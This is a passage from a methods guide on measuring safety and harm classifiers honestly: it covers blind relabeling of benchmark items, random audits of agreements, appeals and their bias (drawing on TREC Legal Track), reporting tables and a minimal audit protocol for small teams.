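| 1,000 items: simple random sample | ±4.9 | ±1.3 |
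| 500 items: 400 disagreements, 20 jointly flagged, 80 jointly safe | ±9.3 | ±1.8 |
| 500 items: simple random sample | ±7.3 | ±1.9 |
| 460 items: 100 disagreements, 60 jointly flagged, 300 jointly safe | ±5.0 | ±1.2 |

The last three rows are for a team limited to 1,000 readings, enough for two readers on at most 500 items. Reviewing all 400 disagreements would leave so few reviews for the agreements that a simple random sample would estimate the detection rate more precisely. Such a team should sample the disagreements too, reviewing 60 of the 200 apparent misses and 40 of the 200 apparent false alarms. This design leaves 80 readings for resolving items on which the two readers differ.

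### Reviewing

Two people should read each item independently, and a third should resolve any disagreement. A second reader matters most for the jointly safe items, because almost all of them are safe and each sampled item represents several others. In the example, a single reader who wrongly marked 1% of safe items as harmful would add about five false harmful items to the ten real ones, lowering the estimated detection rate from 80.7% to about 78%. Two readers seldom make the same careless mistake, though they may still misread the policy in the same way.

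Practice on a few items helps with that. Timm and colleagues had all their annotators label the same ten examples before the main round, and refined the instructions after discussing the differences. Practice examples should come from outside the test set, or the discussion may decide the labels of some test items in advance.

Reviewers should see the item and the policy, but not the label, the classifier's verdict or whether the item is in dispute. Disputed and undisputed items should come in random order. TREC moved toward this arrangement in 2010. Until then, teams that contested a label wrote out their reasons for the senior lawyer who ruled on it. Some teams found this burdensome, and others argued that knowing the earlier label might influence the ruling. In 2010 the lawyers received only the documents and were not told the earlier label or whether a team had contested it.

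The team should also assign items to readers at random. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) reports that one assessor marked 64% of the documents in a batch relevant, while the average for the other batches was 9%. The organizers suspected that this person was looking for documents relevant to any of seven requests instead of one. They dropped the batch, and the remaining sample was still unbiased because they had assigned messages to batches at random.

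Final rulings also need some checking. *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) reexamined labels that senior lawyers had overturned in 2009. Grossman, one of those lawyers, rejudged ten of her own documents without seeing her earlier rulings. She clearly repeated five rulings, reversed three and called two arguable. Cormack had disagreed with her on these documents or found the answer debatable, so they were much harder than average. A team can get a fairer estimate of how consistent its rulings are by slipping a random 5% of items back into the queue.

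A blind reviewer applies the benchmark's policy without knowing whether the verdict changes a label. Once the verdicts are final, someone else can compare them with the labels and mark each change as a plain error, an unclear rule or missing context. If the developer's own policy would give a different answer, as with the pharmacy's questions about ibuprofen, that answer goes in a separate column and does not count as a label error.

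### Reporting

A reader should be able to reconstruct the score from the published counts. For the example, the report might contain the following (the last two rows use further invented numbers):

| What to report | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the original labels | 800 of 1,000 harmful (80.0%); 3,800 of 4,000 safe (95.0%) |
| Adjudicated detection rate | 80.7% (95% interval 77.2–84.2%) |
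| Adjudicated specificity | 95.5% (95% interval 94.7–96.3%) |
| Labels changed: flagged, labeled harmful | 5 of 100 reviewed, out of 800 |
| Labels changed: flagged, labeled safe | 60 of 200 reviewed, out of 200 |
| Labels changed: let through, labeled harmful | 80 of 200 reviewed, out of 200 |
| Labels changed: let through, labeled safe | 10 of 500 reviewed, out of 3,800 |
| Unresolved items | 20 apparent misses; detection rate 80.7% if harmful, 82.3% if safe |
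| Items the developer's own policy would label differently | 25, not counted as errors |

The 87.8% detection rate from relabeling only the disagreements is deliberately omitted because the FDA advises against publishing a table revised that way, and because a reader who saw three detection rates would probably remember the highest.

Timm and colleagues come close to this format. They publish the judge's error rates before and after the second review, with intervals and counts. Reviewers confirmed 58 of the 74 apparent misses and 8 of the 10 apparent false alarms, which lowered the miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6% and the false-positive rate from 2.9% to 2.3%. Only the corresponding counts for the 516 responses on which the judge and the first label agreed are missing.

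All the classifiers in a comparison must be scored on the same labels, and the report should name the version of those labels. Jiang shows how much a version change can matter on a leaderboard that penalizes robot-control models for unsafe events such as knocking over an object. An older version of the scoring software counted many objects as fallen even if the robot never moved, and applied that penalty only when the robot completed its task. On identical recordings, one model's penalty was 2.4 points higher than another's under the old version and 14.2 points lower under the new one. The developers had described the update as a "non-breaking change". Jiang recommends that leaderboards publish a card identifying the scoring version, and a harm benchmark could do the same for its labels.

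The team should not release a partly corrected set of labels as the next official version. In the example, an estimated 101 wrong labels would remain, all of them counting the classifier's errors as correct. The team can instead publish the adjudicated items with their weights, so others can score their own classifiers on them.

### Appeals

Some benchmarks and red-teaming competitions may let participants contest labels. Participants know their own cases well, so appeals can find real errors with little effort, but each side has a reason to contest only the labels that hurt it. Suppose a judge marks 100 of 500 attacks as successful. The attackers contest 60 of the failures and win 40 appeals, which raises the count to 140. If 20 of the original successes were also mislabeled, the count should be 120, but the attackers have no reason to report those errors. Letting the defenders appeal too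 would help, but errors that neither side noticed would remain.

TREC relied entirely on appeals in 2008 and 2009. Law students or professional reviewers labeled a sample of documents, the teams saw the labels and their provisional scores, and a senior lawyer ruled on any labels they contested. In 2009, according to Grossman and Cormack, the teams contested 2,976 of 49,285 labels, and 89% of the appeals succeeded. Most of the errors were simple slips. For example, one reviewer marked an email containing "I'll be shredding 'till 11am" as not relevant to a request about destroying documents.

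But the teams used appeals very unevenly. On that request, a team from the company H5 contested 234 of its 240 conflicts with the labels and won 200 appeals. Another company, Applied Discovery, contested none of its 1,455 conflicts. Across all the 2009 entries, Hedin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between the share of conflicts a team contested and the share of the possible improvement in F1 that it achieved. Appeals may not explain all of this correlation, because the teams that contested most also tended to agree with the labels more often at the start and may have understood the requests better.

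On a request about financial analysts, one team made no appeals and the other contested only a small part of its conflicts. Nobody contested any of the 6,860 "not relevant" labels. Hedin and colleagues concluded that the scores for this request were unreliable. They also warned that their intervals assume every uncontested label is correct.

A team's silence about a label did not mean that it agreed with the label. Adding up all the entries in Hedin and colleagues' counts, the teams contested about 3,800 of roughly 21,000 conflicts, or 18%, though many of the other conflicts may have been mistakes by the software. Grossman and Cormack are more optimistic and reason that the first labels were probably about 95% accurate because the teams had an incentive to contest labels they disagreed with, but these counts don't support that inference.

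In 2010 the organizers therefore sent the senior lawyers some uncontested documents as well. A second assessor had read about a tenth of the messages, partly to find doubtful labels to send. A random sample of the uncontested labels gives a better estimate of how many errors remain, because it also includes documents that both assessors got wrong. The adjudicator should receive contested and uncontested items together, without being told which are which. The weighting is then the same as for disagreements and audited agreements.

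### Rules for reporting diagnostic studies

Medicine has checklists that cover much of this, including *STARD 2015*, a standard for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy. According to its explanation, sensitivity and specificity can differ between studies that define the reference standard differently, so authors should report the definition. *The STARD 2015 list* has 30 items, including whether researchers planned the data collection before performing the tests, whether the people who applied the reference standard knew the test's result, and the full table of test results against reference standard results.

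A safety evaluation could adopt most of these STARD items by replacing "patients" with "prompts". But STARD is a standard for transparency and does not certify that a method is sound, so authors could follow it and still report a score from disagreement-only relabeling, as long as they described how they relabeled.

QUADAS-2, which reviewers use to judge the risk of bias in published diagnostic studies, is more useful for catching the problem. Its questions include whether all patients received a reference standard and whether all received the same one. Disagreement-only relabeling fails the second question because disputed items get the resolver's verdict while the others keep their old labels. A random audit of agreements also leaves most items without the better standard, so a strict reader might mark it down too. But the audit's known selection probabilities allow a correction, and a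 reader has to check that calculation as well as the QUADAS-2 answer.

### Cost, exposure and obvious errors

The most common objection will probably be the review time. If each reading takes two minutes and a tenth of the items need a third reader, the 1,000 reviews in the example take about 70 hours, compared with 28 for the 400 disagreements alone. Long jailbreak transcripts take longer, and chemical or biological ones need scarce experts. If a team can't spare the additional 42 hours, its quickest honest option is to publish the raw agreement without a relabeled score, which takes no review time.

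Reviewers' exposure to disturbing or dangerous material is a more serious concern. The audit adds less of this material than the disagreements do, because most audited items come from the jointly safe cell. In the example, 105 of the 600 audited agreements are harmful (17.5%), compared with 180 of the 400 disagreements (45%). Reviewers should be able to decline an item, but the team must then pass it to someone else or count it as unresolved. Dropping declined items would remove the worst content from the test set, and the score would no longer cover the cases that matter most.

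Maintainers can fix obvious label errors, such as marking "Tell me a joke about men" as dangerous, without waiting for a full audit or two blind reviewers. But they should look for the same kind of error throughout the benchmark, including in prompts that the classifier also flagged. They should then give the corrected labels a new version number and rescore every classifier on them. Any change in the scores comes from the labels, so a developer shouldn't present it as an improvement in the classifier.

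### A minimum version for a small team

A small team can leave out most of the machinery if it makes a more modest claim:

1. Write a one-page policy and freeze the classifier.
2. Publish the raw counts as agreement with the benchmark's labels.
3. Shuffle the disagreements, or a random sample of them, with 100 random items from the jointly safe cell.
4. Have two people judge every item without seeing the label or the verdict.
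5. Report what they found in each cell, and calculate how many hidden harmful items would cancel the improvement.

In Timm and colleagues' data, the judge and the first label agreed that 330 responses were not jailbreaks. If 17 of those were jailbreaks, the miss rate would return to its original 28.5%, assuming that the responses both marked as jailbreaks really were. If two reviewers each read the same random 100 of the 330 and found no jailbreaks, we could be 95% confident that at most 8 of the 330 were jailbreaks and that the miss rate was at most 26.0%. At two minutes per response, the reviewers would need about seven hours in total.

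If the reviewers found five hidden jailbreaks, the best estimate of the total would be 16 or 17, and nearly all of the improvement would disappear. The team should then publish the raw figure and enlarge the audit before claiming a better one.
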